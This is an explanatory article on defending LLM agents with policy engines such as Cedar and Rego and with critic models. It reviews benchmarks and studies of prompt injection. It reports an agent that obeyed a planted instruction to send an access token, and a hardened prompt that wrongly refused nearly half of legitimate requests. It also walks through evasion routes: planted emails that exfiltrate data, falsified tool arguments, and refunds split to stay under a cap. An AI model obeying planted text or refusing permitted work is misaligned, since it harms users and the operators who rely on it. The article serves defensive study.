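# Policy-as-Code and Multi-Agent Critique as Security Controls for LLM Applications

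## How LLM applications are attacked and where a check can stand

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the output, whether as an answer in a chat or as a decision about what to do next. An application is an agent if the model chooses actions one at a time and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Developers now connect agents to mailboxes, bank accounts and source code, so hostile text that reaches the model can do real damage. Developers therefore put checks around the model. Some are written rules that an ordinary program enforces, and others are additional models that review the first model's proposed answers and actions.

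When a user asks an email assistant to summarize the week's messages, the application combines the request with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a list of functions the model may use, then sends the whole text to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run one function with certain arguments. In this case, the call is to run `read_inbox`, starting from Monday. The application runs the function, adds the messages to the text and sends the longer text back. This loop continues until the model writes the summary.

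Suppose one message comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to fetch the company's customer list and mail it to an outside address. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) describes this attack on an assistant that can send mail and query a customer database. If the model obeys, its next outputs are a database query and a `send_email` call. Both are well formed and run with the user's permissions. The attacker needs neither a stolen password nor a bug in the mail software.

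A language model receives everything as one stream of text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. A database programmer can pass a customer's input as a parameter, which the database will never execute, but a model has no equivalent. Developers can mark outside text with tags or train models to give it less authority, but neither method is guaranteed to work.

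Some of the risk comes from the task itself, because the agent has to act on text that somebody else wrote. One ordinary task in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack, is to pay a bill using the payment details in a text file. Neelou and colleagues describe a hostile version, an invoice whose hidden text replaces the supplier's account number with the attacker's. An agent that ignored everything in the file would be safe from this attack but could not pay the bill.

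### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

An *indirect prompt injection* is a set of instructions planted in content that an agent reads. A *jailbreak* is a prompt from the user that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the harm is usually in the answer, so a check can read the answer before anyone sees it. The email assistant's user has done nothing wrong, and the harm is an action the assistant takes in the user's name. The assistant may then write a perfectly good summary, so a check that reads only the final answer would miss the harm.

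The difference also affects how much ordinary access control can do. When a user tries to talk an assistant into revealing records above their clearance, a permission check on the database stops them. But the victim of the planted email is allowed to see the customer list and to write to strangers, so a rule that checks only the user's permissions will allow both steps.

### Policy engines and critics

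To stop the `send_email` call, the developer has to put a check between the model's request and the function. The call waits at this *enforcement point* until it is allowed or denied. Under *policy-as-code*, a program called a *policy engine* makes that decision by comparing the request with rules written in a machine-readable language. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source cloud software, says that teams can version and test policy rules and that audit evidence accumulates without extra work. CNCF was writing about reviewing AI-generated code, but the mechanism is the same for tool calls.

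A rule for the assistant might allow `send_email` when every recipient has an address at the company. Most such systems aimed at security also use *default deny*, which means the engine denies any call that no rule allows. The stranger's address matches no rule, so the engine returns a denial and the function never runs. The wording of the planted sentence doesn't affect this decision, because the engine receives only a function name, an address and perhaps the user's identity.

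The same rule also blocks the user from answering a customer. If the developer adds customers' addresses to the list, the rule no longer stops an attacker with a customer's account. CNCF says deterministic engines do well on clear yes-or-no rules, and it suggests that language models and people review ambiguous cases.

A model in that reviewing position is a *critic*, which examines another model's output or proposed action and can reject it. If a user asked for a summary and the agent proposed emailing the customer list to a stranger, a critic could flag the mismatch even if nobody had written a rule about addresses. But the critic is also a language model, so the attacker's sentence may work on it too if that sentence appears in its input. Debenedetti and colleagues declined to use a model as judge in AgentDojo's scoring because an injection that redirects the agent might also redirect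 the judge.

### The reference monitor

The demands on an enforcement mechanism are much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on what that would take. The panel was concerned about a malicious user who writes a program to subvert the operating system, on which all the protection depends. It held that designers had to build security in from the start, and that the controls had to cover what the operating system does on a user's behalf as well as what the user does directly. The latter requirement is relevant to agents because they are also software acting on a user's behalf.

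This work produced the concept of the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that stands between every user or program and every piece of data. It must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to verify that it is correct.

The email assistant can easily fail the first demand. If the agent can also run commands on a computer that sends mail, a rule attached to `send_email` protects very little. Tampering becomes possible if the agent can edit the file that stores its rules. A policy engine with a page of rules has a fair chance of meeting all three demands, although verifying the engine does not ensure that the rules are sensible. A critic is less likely to meet all three. An application can call it before every action, but nobody can establish what it will accept by inspecting billions of model parameters, and the text it reviews may be an attempt to tamper with its judgement.

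### Rules that the model must choose to follow

The term policy-as-code is loose enough to cover something quite different. A2AS, a proposed security layer for agents, has a component called "codified policies". Developers write these rules in a formal language or in plain English and manage them as code, with versions and tests. The application then inserts them into the model's context window, the text that the model reads before each response. In an example from Neelou and colleagues, the rules prohibit an email assistant from sending or modifying mail and from processing messages labelled confidential. The assistant then leaves ten confidential messages out of its summary.

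Nothing in that arrangement stops a tool call. The model reads the rule and the attacker's text in the same context window, and the rule holds only if the model gives it priority. Neelou and colleagues call this weakness "security reasoning drift" and acknowledge that models may misread the policies or comply only in part, and that small models may lack the reasoning the method needs. By the definition used here, codified policies are versioned instructions rather than policy-as-code, which requires a program outside the model to enforce the rules.

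A2AS does contain such a program. Its "behaviour certificates" list what an agent may do, and code in the application checks tool parameters and resource requests against the list. A developer could put the read-only rule in the model's context or in a certificate. If the rule were in a certificate, the application would refuse the `send_email` call regardless of the model's output. In-context rules, however, can express things that are hard to formalise, such as a ban on processing personal information "in any form". They may well also reduce the number of bad calls that reach the enforcement point. Neelou and colleagues expect in-context defences to lower attack success significantly, but give no measurements.

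In September 2026 guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that "the model is never the control". They want applications to filter records by the user's permissions before the model sees them. They call default deny at the tool call the most critical architectural pattern for agents, and name Open Policy Agent and Cedar, the rule language behind Amazon's agent controls, as ways to implement it. They also want high-impact actions sent to a person, regardless of the system's confidence.

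The guidance also warns against combining sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside world in one component. An email assistant has all three almost by definition. Brauchler (2025) proposed a stricter rule in *When Guardrails Arent Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Under this rule, a model exposed to untrusted data should not be able to read or write sensitive resources. Taken literally, that rules out an email assistant, because a mailbox contains both untrusted and sensitive data.

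The SANS and AWS advice rests on argument and experience, and it has a commercial side. The SANS Institute lists AWS, Google and Microsoft as sponsors of sessions in the programme around the eBook that contains the advice, and AWS's *Agentic security*, a post promoting the chapter, recommends AWS products. The post also gives a good technical reason to distrust prompts: the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one request and a violation on the next.

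Dhuri tried to measure the difference between written advice and enforcement in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a single-author preprint from November 2026. The study tested three coding agents, which edit and run software: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The advice was a rules file of about 300 words that each agent read from the project folder. The tasks put something forbidden within reach: a network route marked "do not use", a destructive administrative command, a planted instruction to send off an access token, or an invented software package. For all but the package, Dhuri could place a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a filter with a fixed table of forbidden requests and no model inside. Dhuri switched off the vendors' own permission prompts, so the results do not show how the products behave as normally sold.

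Behind the gate, agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the file and 2 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With no gate, and with a neutral file containing no checkable rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. In one of those, OpenCode wrote in its closing message that the planted step sent a token to an additional endpoint, and that it had complied anyway because the target was a local service.

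The study lacks the most important comparison, between agents with and without the rules file when the gate is off. Dhuri had planned to run it, but a script error kept the gate on for both groups, so the results can't show whether the file changes how often agents take prohibited actions. One result hints that it might, though five runs per group is very little evidence. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. With the file, the token never reached the service, and the gate blocked a single attempt.

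Dhuri's stronger evidence on consistency comes from ordinary programming tasks. The file required agents to protect repeatable operations against being applied twice, and also to do exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI applied the protection to routes that the tasks had not named, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent. The scores of three other agents with the same file changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri concedes that Codex CLI's reading was defensible, but a security control cannot depend on which agent reads it. The gate worked only because Dhuri could list the forbidden requests in advance.

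### Measuring a check

Four quantities recur in the experiments on these defences. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that a check lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks. *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the application completes with the check in place.

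Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 messages, 10 of which contain planted instructions, and a filter blocks 9 of those 10 along with 30 of the 990 harmless ones. The miss rate is 10 per cent and the false-positive rate is about 3 per cent. If the model obeys half of the planted instructions that reach it, the attack success rate is 0.10 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 such messages has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

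False positives compound in the same way. If the filter wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless messages and the application aborts on any flag, a harmless 20-message task fails almost half the time (1 − 0.97²⁰ is about 46 per cent). Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that scanned every tool result and aborted on an alarm, and its false positives cut utility significantly.

These rates also depend on who is attacking. A fixed attack set is a list of hostile texts that someone wrote before seeing the defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker studies the defence and changes the text to get past it. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that, for any specific attack, it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops it but is still weak. An adaptive attacker who can also use everything on the fixed list can do at least as well as the list, so a fixed-set result is at best a lower bound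 on that attacker's success. Anderson made a related point about the teams that tried to break into computers in the 1970s. When such a team failed, the owner learned only that the system's security was unknown.

### How AgentDojo works

Many of the figures that developers of agent defences report come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four workplaces with working tools and made-up data. Each workplace has *user tasks*, such as counting the day's appointments, and *injection tasks*, which are the attacker's goals, such as mailing a security code to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases in the original version.

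| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

For each case, the benchmark places the hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in an email body or on a web page, and where the agent will encounter it during the task. After the agent runs, ordinary code inspects the simulated world. One function tests whether the user's task was completed correctly, and another tests whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues report utility without attacks, utility under attack and the attack success rate.

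AgentDojo has grown and remains in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers on all four suites. Researchers can add new attacks, including adaptive ones, so a score means little unless it is reported with the attack used. The original paper includes a mild form of adaptation, in which the attacker can only pick the best of four set wordings for each case. This raised the success rate by another 10 per cent over the strongest single wording.

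The 2024 results are out of date as a ranking of models, but they show how the scores can mislead. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. A low attack success rate can therefore come from incompetence, so it needs a utility figure beside it. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks succeeded in 92 per cent of Slack cases but never on one travel goal, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal details. The model often did one of the two, which the scoring counts as a failed attack even though either action could harm a real user.

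Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a simple restriction on tools. Before reading any outside data, the model picks the tools the task needs, and it can use no others afterwards. An assistant asked for a summary would keep `read_inbox` and lose `send_email`. Attack success against GPT-4o fell to 7.5 per cent. In 17 per cent of the cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the restriction could not block the attack without also blocking the task. Limits on tools also would not help against a hotel listing whose hidden text makes the assistant recommend that hotel, because the attack needs no forbidden call.

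## Cedar rules on tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a policy engine as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers in thirteen regions have had access since 3 March 2026. Developers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language AWS designed for specifying who may do what in an application.

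AWS tells developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor and puts the enforcement point outside both the agent and its tools (*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*).

### One refund from agent to tool

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an agent that can issue refunds. A staff member signs in and asks it to refund $150 on order 12345. The model responds with a tool call that names the refund function, the order and the amount. The agent sends this call to the AgentCore gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. The gateway also receives the staff member's login token, a record from the shop's login service that lists facts about the user, such as their role.

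The gateway combines the token and the call into a Cedar request with four parts. In the format that AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out, this refund would look as follows:

| Part | Value | Where the gateway gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who) | user-123, with the role `refund-agent` | the login token |
| Action (what) | `process_refund` | the tool name in the model's call |
| Resource (on what) | this gateway | the gateway's own identifier |
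| Context (details) | order 12345, amount 150 | the arguments in the model's call |

The last column matters most for security. AWS points out that the model writes the arguments but cannot invent or alter what comes from the token. A planted instruction can therefore change the function, the order number and the amount, but it can't give the user a new role.

The gateway calls the refund function only if the policy engine allows the request. Developers can also set the engine to log its decisions without blocking any requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* describes this option as a way to test rules before production.

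The gateway also hides from the agent every tool that the current rules would always deny. AWS says this eliminates an entire class of risk, because the model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. That seems too strong, since a planted instruction could name the tool. The gateway would still refuse the call, so the protection comes from the rules, and hiding the tools mostly prevents wasted attempts.

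### How Cedar decides

AWS's launch post includes a rule that lets users with the role `refund-agent` issue refunds below $200. In simplified form it reads:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 200
};
```

The first line is the rule's scope, which here covers any user but only one function. The `when` clause adds conditions. A rule that starts with `forbid` has the same form and takes permission away.

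For each request, the engine finds the rules whose scope and conditions are all true. It allows the request if at least one of those rules is a permit and none is a forbid, and otherwise denies it (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A request that matches no rule is therefore denied by default. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because the engine only checks whether any permit matched and whether any forbid did. If a shop adds a rule that forbids interns from issuing refunds, no permit rule, however broad, will override it.

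Cedar rules can compare values, look up attributes and test group membership. Unlike code in an ordinary programming language, they have no general loops and can't save data or contact another system. Evaluation therefore always ends, and the same rules, request and stored data always produce the same decision.

Cedar's engine ignores any rule that fails during evaluation, for instance because it reads an attribute that doesn't exist (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). Ignoring a broken permit rule can only lead to a denial, but ignoring a broken forbid rule can let through a request it was meant to stop. Cedar's validator reduces this risk by checking rules against a description of the application's data and rejecting those that could hit a type error or a missing attribute. AgentCore runs this check when a developer creates a rule.

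A valid forbid rule can still be weak. AWS gives an example that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. (Its *Policy Overview* lists date comparisons as unsupported, so the two may describe different versions.) The order date in this rule is an argument of the tool call, so the model supplies it. A hijacked agent could enter last week's date, and the rule would not match.

If the date were optional, the agent could also leave it out. The validator would require the rule to check that the date is present before reading it, and a forbid rule with that check would not block a call without a date. Making the 90-day limit a condition of the permit rule would deny calls that omit the date, but a false date would still pass. To prevent that, the shop has to take the date from its own order records.

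### Four refund requests

The $200 rule reads two facts, the role in the token and the amount in the call. Suppose four kinds of request arrive from the same signed-in staff member:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $150 refund that the staff member asked for | Allow | Role and amount both satisfy the rule |
| $5,000 refund that an injection asked for | Deny | Amount is too high and no other rule permits it |
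| $150 refund to the wrong customer | Allow | The rule never looks at the customer |
| Ten refunds of $150 in a row | Allow all ten | The rule sees each refund alone |

The rule stops the $5,000 refund, but it only caps the damage from one call. It doesn't detect the attack, so the engine would have allowed the refund if the planted text had specified $199.

To stop the refund to the wrong customer, the developer needs a condition that limits refunds to the customer whose case is open. A similar condition is easy to write in the to-do list application that Cutler and colleagues use as an example. The resource in each request is a list, the application's database supplies the list's owner, and a rule can require the user to be that owner. In AgentCore's request format, the resource is the gateway and the order is only a string in the arguments, so the engine has no record of whose order it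 is.

One solution is for the login service to put the customer's number in the token when a staff member opens a case. The refund function would then take a customer number as well as an order number, and the rule would gain a condition:

```
context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("case_customer")
```

A call that names another customer now fails, but a hijacked agent could still pair the right customer number with somebody else's order. The policy doesn't cover this case, so the application's refund function must also check that the order belongs to the customer making the request.

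The ten refunds total $1,500, and rewriting the conditions can't prevent this while each request contains only a role, an order and an amount. The engine bases its decision on the rules, the current request and any stored data the application provides. Cedar rules can't store anything, so when the tenth refund arrives, the engine has no record of the other nine. An attacker could get the full $5,000 with 25 refunds of $199 and one of $25.

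Any record of earlier refunds has to come from outside Cedar. A separate program could add up each staff member's refunds for the day and include the total in the request. If a rule required the total plus the new amount to stay within $500, three refunds of $150 would pass and a fourth would fail, because the total would reach $600. The program would also have to reserve each amount before the refund runs. Otherwise, if an agent sent ten calls at once, all ten might be checked against a total of zero. Research systems such as CaMeL and Tether build some history into the policy layer by recording where each piece of data came from.

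### Checking every possible request

A person can find the gaps in a single refund rule by reading it, but AgentCore accepts up to 1,000 rules per engine, and people make mistakes about how that many combine. Cedar is restricted enough that a program can check some properties of a rule set for every possible request, including ones nobody thought to test.

The program is an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Developers can use it to check whether a new rule set allows any request that the old one denied. Cedar's tools translate both sets into formulas, and the solver searches for such a request. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. If it proves that the conditions can't all be true, no such request exists and the new set grants nothing extra.

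AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* uses a photo-sharing application as its example. One long rule lets people view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits it into three shorter rules, which permit owners to view their photos, permit anyone to view image files, and forbid access to private files. The comparison tool reports that the new set is less permissive. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, so owners have lost access to their own private photos. When the developer applies the privacy condition only to the image rule, the tool confirms that the new rules are equivalent to the original.

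Mistakes that make a rule too permissive are more dangerous. In an example from AWS, a rule gives a discount on bulk orders but excludes limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it now gives the discount to an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule would have refused. AgentCore checks for contradictory and redundant rules when a developer attaches a rule set to a gateway. It also runs these checks on rules that it drafts from plain English.

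These exact answers are possible partly because Cedar leaves out unrestricted loops, which would make it impossible to decide in general whether two rules always agree. Group membership is still hard to analyze because groups can contain other groups, and the analysis depends on the assumption that no group contains itself. Stating that assumption for all possible groups would make the problem undecidable, and in practice the solver might time out or return "unknown". Evaluating a Cedar rule involves only a finite set of users, groups and resources, so Cutler and colleagues state the assumption for that set alone and show that the answers remain exact. On their three example applications, a query took 75 milliseconds on average.

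The solver compares rules with other rules or with a property that someone has written down, so it can't detect that a shop forgot to account for customers. The $200 rule would pass because it contains no contradictions.

### What AWS has proved

AWS has also proved theorems about Cedar itself using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties, including that Cedar denies requests by default, that forbid rules override permit rules, that rule order doesn't matter, and that Cedar always terminates. They also proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error. In the process, they found and fixed four bugs in the validator.

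Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, and AWS relies on testing to show that it matches the model. Disselkoen and colleagues generate millions of random rules and requests each day, run them through both programs and look for any difference in the results. These comparisons, together with direct tests of the Rust code, had found 21 further bugs by 2024. Six came from comparing the two programs' authorization decisions, which matter most for security.

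Random testing can miss bugs when the generator rarely produces the inputs that trigger them. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that could in theory produce any whole number but gives zero half the time and almost never a number above 30. Tests that use it would probably miss a bug that only large numbers trigger. Ng and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, built a library for proving how often a generator produces each kind of input, and applied it to the generation of Cedar rules.

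*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the proofs to the solver-based tools. The proofs cover five analyses, including checks of whether a rule set denies everything and whether two sets are equivalent. If the solver is correct, these analyses miss no violations and raise no false alarms. Here too, AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the Lean version. When Torlak tried a demonstration tool on eight published example applications, it found potential mistakes in three.

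In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language*, AWS says it has not seen anyone else offer this type of mathematical guarantee for keeping agents within boundaries. The guarantee concerns the policy language. The proofs show that Cedar's model and analysis tools behave as defined, but not that $200 is the right limit, that the gateway fills in each request correctly, or that every refund goes through the gateway.

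### Rego, the more expressive alternative

Open Policy Agent, the other engine that the SANS and AWS guidance names, uses a language called Rego. Cutler and colleagues compare the two languages, though they designed Cedar and so are not neutral. Rego is based on Datalog, a logic language for querying data, and it can express more than Cedar, including recursive rules and different ways to combine rules that conflict. But Rego has no built-in concept of allow or deny, so each team has to set up default deny itself, and later readers have to work out how. No program can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so an exact comparison tool like Cedar's would be difficult to build for Rego.

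Cutler and colleagues also found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on their three applications. In one test with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. This difference matters less for agents, because both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

### A correct gate that newer services never called

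Analyzing a rule also can't show whether the application uses it. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, published on 24 August 2026, describes this failure in a demonstration agent for bank support. The bank required the agent to have verified authorization before reading or changing data about any customer, account or loan in a sensitive risk tier. The agent already had a gate for deposit accounts, which ran on the server, followed fixed rules and had passed its tests. The gate automatically covered new VIP deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services added later never called it.

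Microsoft uses the case to present two of its open-source tools, ASSERT and Agent Control Specification (ACS). ASSERT generates test conversations from a written requirement and runs them against the agent, and these tests exposed the uncovered services. Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Control Specification* presents ACS as the layer that makes languages like Rego usable for agents, by specifying when an agent must consult its rules and what information the engine receives. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, there are eight such points in an agent's run, and the rules can be written in either Rego or Cedar.

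Microsoft ran three versions of the agent on the same 72 test prompts. The original broke the requirement in 8 per cent of cases, a version with a more defensive prompt in 6 per cent, and a version with a shared Rego rule in none. None of the three versions refused a legitimate request.

The new rule checks the record's risk tier rather than which service the record came from. For reads, it runs after the tool has fetched the record, because the tier is included in the returned data, and it denies access if the tier is sensitive. One rule can therefore cover deposits, loans and any other service that labels its records the same way.

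The evidence for the rule is modest. Microsoft generated the prompts and says the results illustrate a workflow and do not measure how often such failures occur in production. Even if the prompts had been a random sample, zero failures in 72 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. Nobody adapted the prompts to the new rule. The original agent's 8 per cent failure rate is also a poor guide to its security, because an attacker who knew about the gap could ask about loans.

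The rule in Microsoft's post also has coverage gaps. It applies only to functions on a list of reading tools, and it treats a record with no risk-tier label as "standard", so it would not stop a new service that used an unlisted function or left out the label. The bank no longer has to remember to call the gate in every service, but it does have to remember the label and the list entry, which is easier to check but can still go wrong.

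In a second test, on 120 cases, Microsoft studied customers who used pressure or false authority to get the agent to act. No structured field distinguished those requests from honest ones, so Microsoft could not write a rule to block them. It added a classifier, a model that labels each request, and compared it with a hardened prompt. Both stopped all the coercive requests, but the hardened prompt led the agent to mishandle 47 per cent of legitimate requests. The rate was 27 per cent both with the classifier and in the original agent.

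AgentCore's default deny handles one version of the bank's problem. If a developer connects a loan service to the gateway and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the service. Somebody will notice the broken feature, whereas the bank's missing checks caused no visible trouble. A rule that permits every action removes this advantage, because it also covers functions that developers add later.

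The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* states that the policy engine intercepts all agent traffic through AgentCore gateways. An agent that can run its own code, or that holds a password for the refund database, has a way to issue refunds without going through the gateway, which then fails the first requirement of a reference monitor. Developers have to block such access with network settings and credentials, for instance by making the refund service accept calls only from the gateway.

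AWS's announcements, security post and developer guide for the feature report no attack test, attack success rate or utility figure. AWS claims that the model can't circumvent the gateway because the gateway sits between the model and its tools. That argument is sound for forbidden calls, provided every tool is behind the gateway. An attacker can still use permitted calls, such as the $199 refund, and the damage those could do depends on the rules each customer writes.

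## Translating a written medical-records policy into code

The $200 refund limit was easy to code because it was already precise. Most organisations start from long policies written for employees, and somebody has to decide how each sentence applies to a program that receives only tool calls. Two research groups tried to translate the same policy into code, for an agent that works on patients' medical records. One group wrote the checks by hand, and the other had a language model draft them in Cedar.

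The agent comes from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which a model looks up patients, records measurements and orders medication or other services in a simulated records system. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026) created one in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They first asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules, without mentioning that the rules might become code, and got 50. They then ran an automated hazard analysis, which lists ways a system could cause harm and derives requirements from them. It produced 5,138 candidates, which the team reduced to 38 more rules by sampling, merging and splitting. No medical expert took part, and Hong and colleagues caution that the 88 rules may not match what practitioners would require.

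### From 88 rules to 23 checks

Thirty-one of the 88 rules were outside the agent's control. Some only stated a fact, some described the whole system (a ban on permanently storing personal data, for example), and some referred to things the tools could not do. Of the remaining 57, Hong and colleagues judged that a program could enforce 34. The benchmark already enforced one of these. Ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug, though a hospital could presumably add them. The team coded the other 23 by hand.

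About half of the 34 rules needed only a check on the arguments of a tool call. Others needed a fixed format for calls, a confirmation prompt that the program itself shows, or a standard message in place of one the model composes. Only five required the program to track earlier events or the flow of data, for example to block all other tools until the user logs in.

Hong and colleagues also studied policies for an airline agent and an in-car assistant, and found four kinds of rule that are hard to code. A program can't check whether a medical assistant has stayed neutral in tone, or whether it made up a sentence in its answer. Rules that prescribe the order of a conversation and rules that call for common sense are also hard to code. For instance, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that locks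 the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule, but it would also turn away a customer who asks for "something for my trouble".

### Results with the hand-written checks

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 with three sets of tools. The first let the agent compose its own web requests, the second offered eight specific functions, and the third added the 23 checks to those functions. The system prompt contained the full policy in all three setups. The team also generated 50 hostile tasks, in which the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking one of the 23 rules.

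| Tools | Ordinary runs with a violation | Hostile runs with a violation | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free-form web requests | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Eight functions | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| Eight functions with checks | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The zeros were guaranteed because the same 23 checks both define a violation and block it. They give no information about compliance with the policy's other rules. The first two rows are more useful, showing that GPT-5 broke at least one of the coded rules in 23 to 39 per cent of runs, even with the policy in its prompt and nobody trying to mislead it.

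Adding the checks to the eight functions raised task completion from 59 to 67 per cent. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between 64 and 67 per cent could be. Hong and colleagues think the error messages may explain the rise. A blocked call returned a message identifying the rule it broke, so the agent could correct the call and finish the task.

Some of the checks have the same weakness as the 90-day refund rule, because the agent supplies the facts they compare. In the airline example, the function for cancelling a ticket gains a customer number as an argument, which the check compares with the ticket's owner. A hijacked agent could enter the owner's number. Hong and colleagues added arguments of this kind to six of the eight medical functions. Their hostile tasks applied pressure only through the user's messages, so the experiment did not test instructions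 planted in a patient's record.

### Drafting rules with a model and two critics

Hand-coding takes a programmer's time for every rule. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate the work for the same medical policy. All three work at Sondera, which publishes open-source software for enforcing Cedar rules on agents. Their pipeline has four steps:

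1. A program converts the agent's tool definitions into a Cedar schema, a description of which functions exist and what type each argument has.
2. A model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own tools check the draft for syntax errors, references to things missing from the schema, conflicting rules and rules that have no effect. Any errors go back to the drafting model, which gets up to three retries.
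4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the prose, and another call to the same model verifies that judgement. Its criticism also goes back to the drafting model, and the loop repeats until the rules pass.

The critic reads the policy and the draft rules before the agent runs, so text planted in a patient's record never reaches it. At run time, the Cedar engine alone decides whether to allow each request. But any error the critic misses will affect every matching request until somebody notices. Mondl and colleagues do not report how many errors each critic caught.

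The final set has 39 forbid rules and one permit rule that allows everything, so requests are no longer denied by default. The paper's description of the system as fail-closed refers only to what happens when the policy engine itself fails.

Only 19 of the 39 forbid rules cite the written policy. The other 20 cite the server code where Hong and colleagues had put their checks. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe constraints from that code because the policy text did not contain them and a fair comparison required including them. About half of the rule set was therefore translated from one programming language to another, which is much easier than translating prose.

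### What the block rates measure

Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs from Hong's three sets of tools, not by running an agent behind them. They passed each recorded request through the Cedar engine and counted the runs that it would have blocked. They report this count for all runs and for runs in which the agent attempted a write, meaning a change to the records. The last column below is the difference between the two counts.

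| Tasks and tools | Runs breaking Hong's 23 rules | All runs blocked by Cedar | Runs with a write attempt blocked | Other runs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, web requests | 39% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary, eight functions | 23% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary, with Hong's checks | 0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Hostile, web requests | 78% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
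| Hostile, eight functions | 62% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Hostile, with Hong's checks | 0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

Cedar's block rate was higher than Hong's violation rate except for the agents that composed their own web requests, where Cedar blocked 30 per cent of ordinary runs against Hong's 39 per cent. The paper describes Cedar's rate as consistently higher and says this is because the drafted rules cover more of the policy. Stricter rules would also raise the rate, and the paper never states how many of the 88 rules its Cedar set covers.

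The figures for write attempts, which Mondl and colleagues consider their stronger result, can't distinguish blocked violations from blocked legitimate work. A single rule that refused every write would have scored 100 per cent in all six rows, while leaving the agent unable to do half its job. The ordinary tasks were not designed to provoke violations, so many of the blocked writes may have been legitimate. The paper reports neither which of those runs completed their task nor which writes followed the policy.

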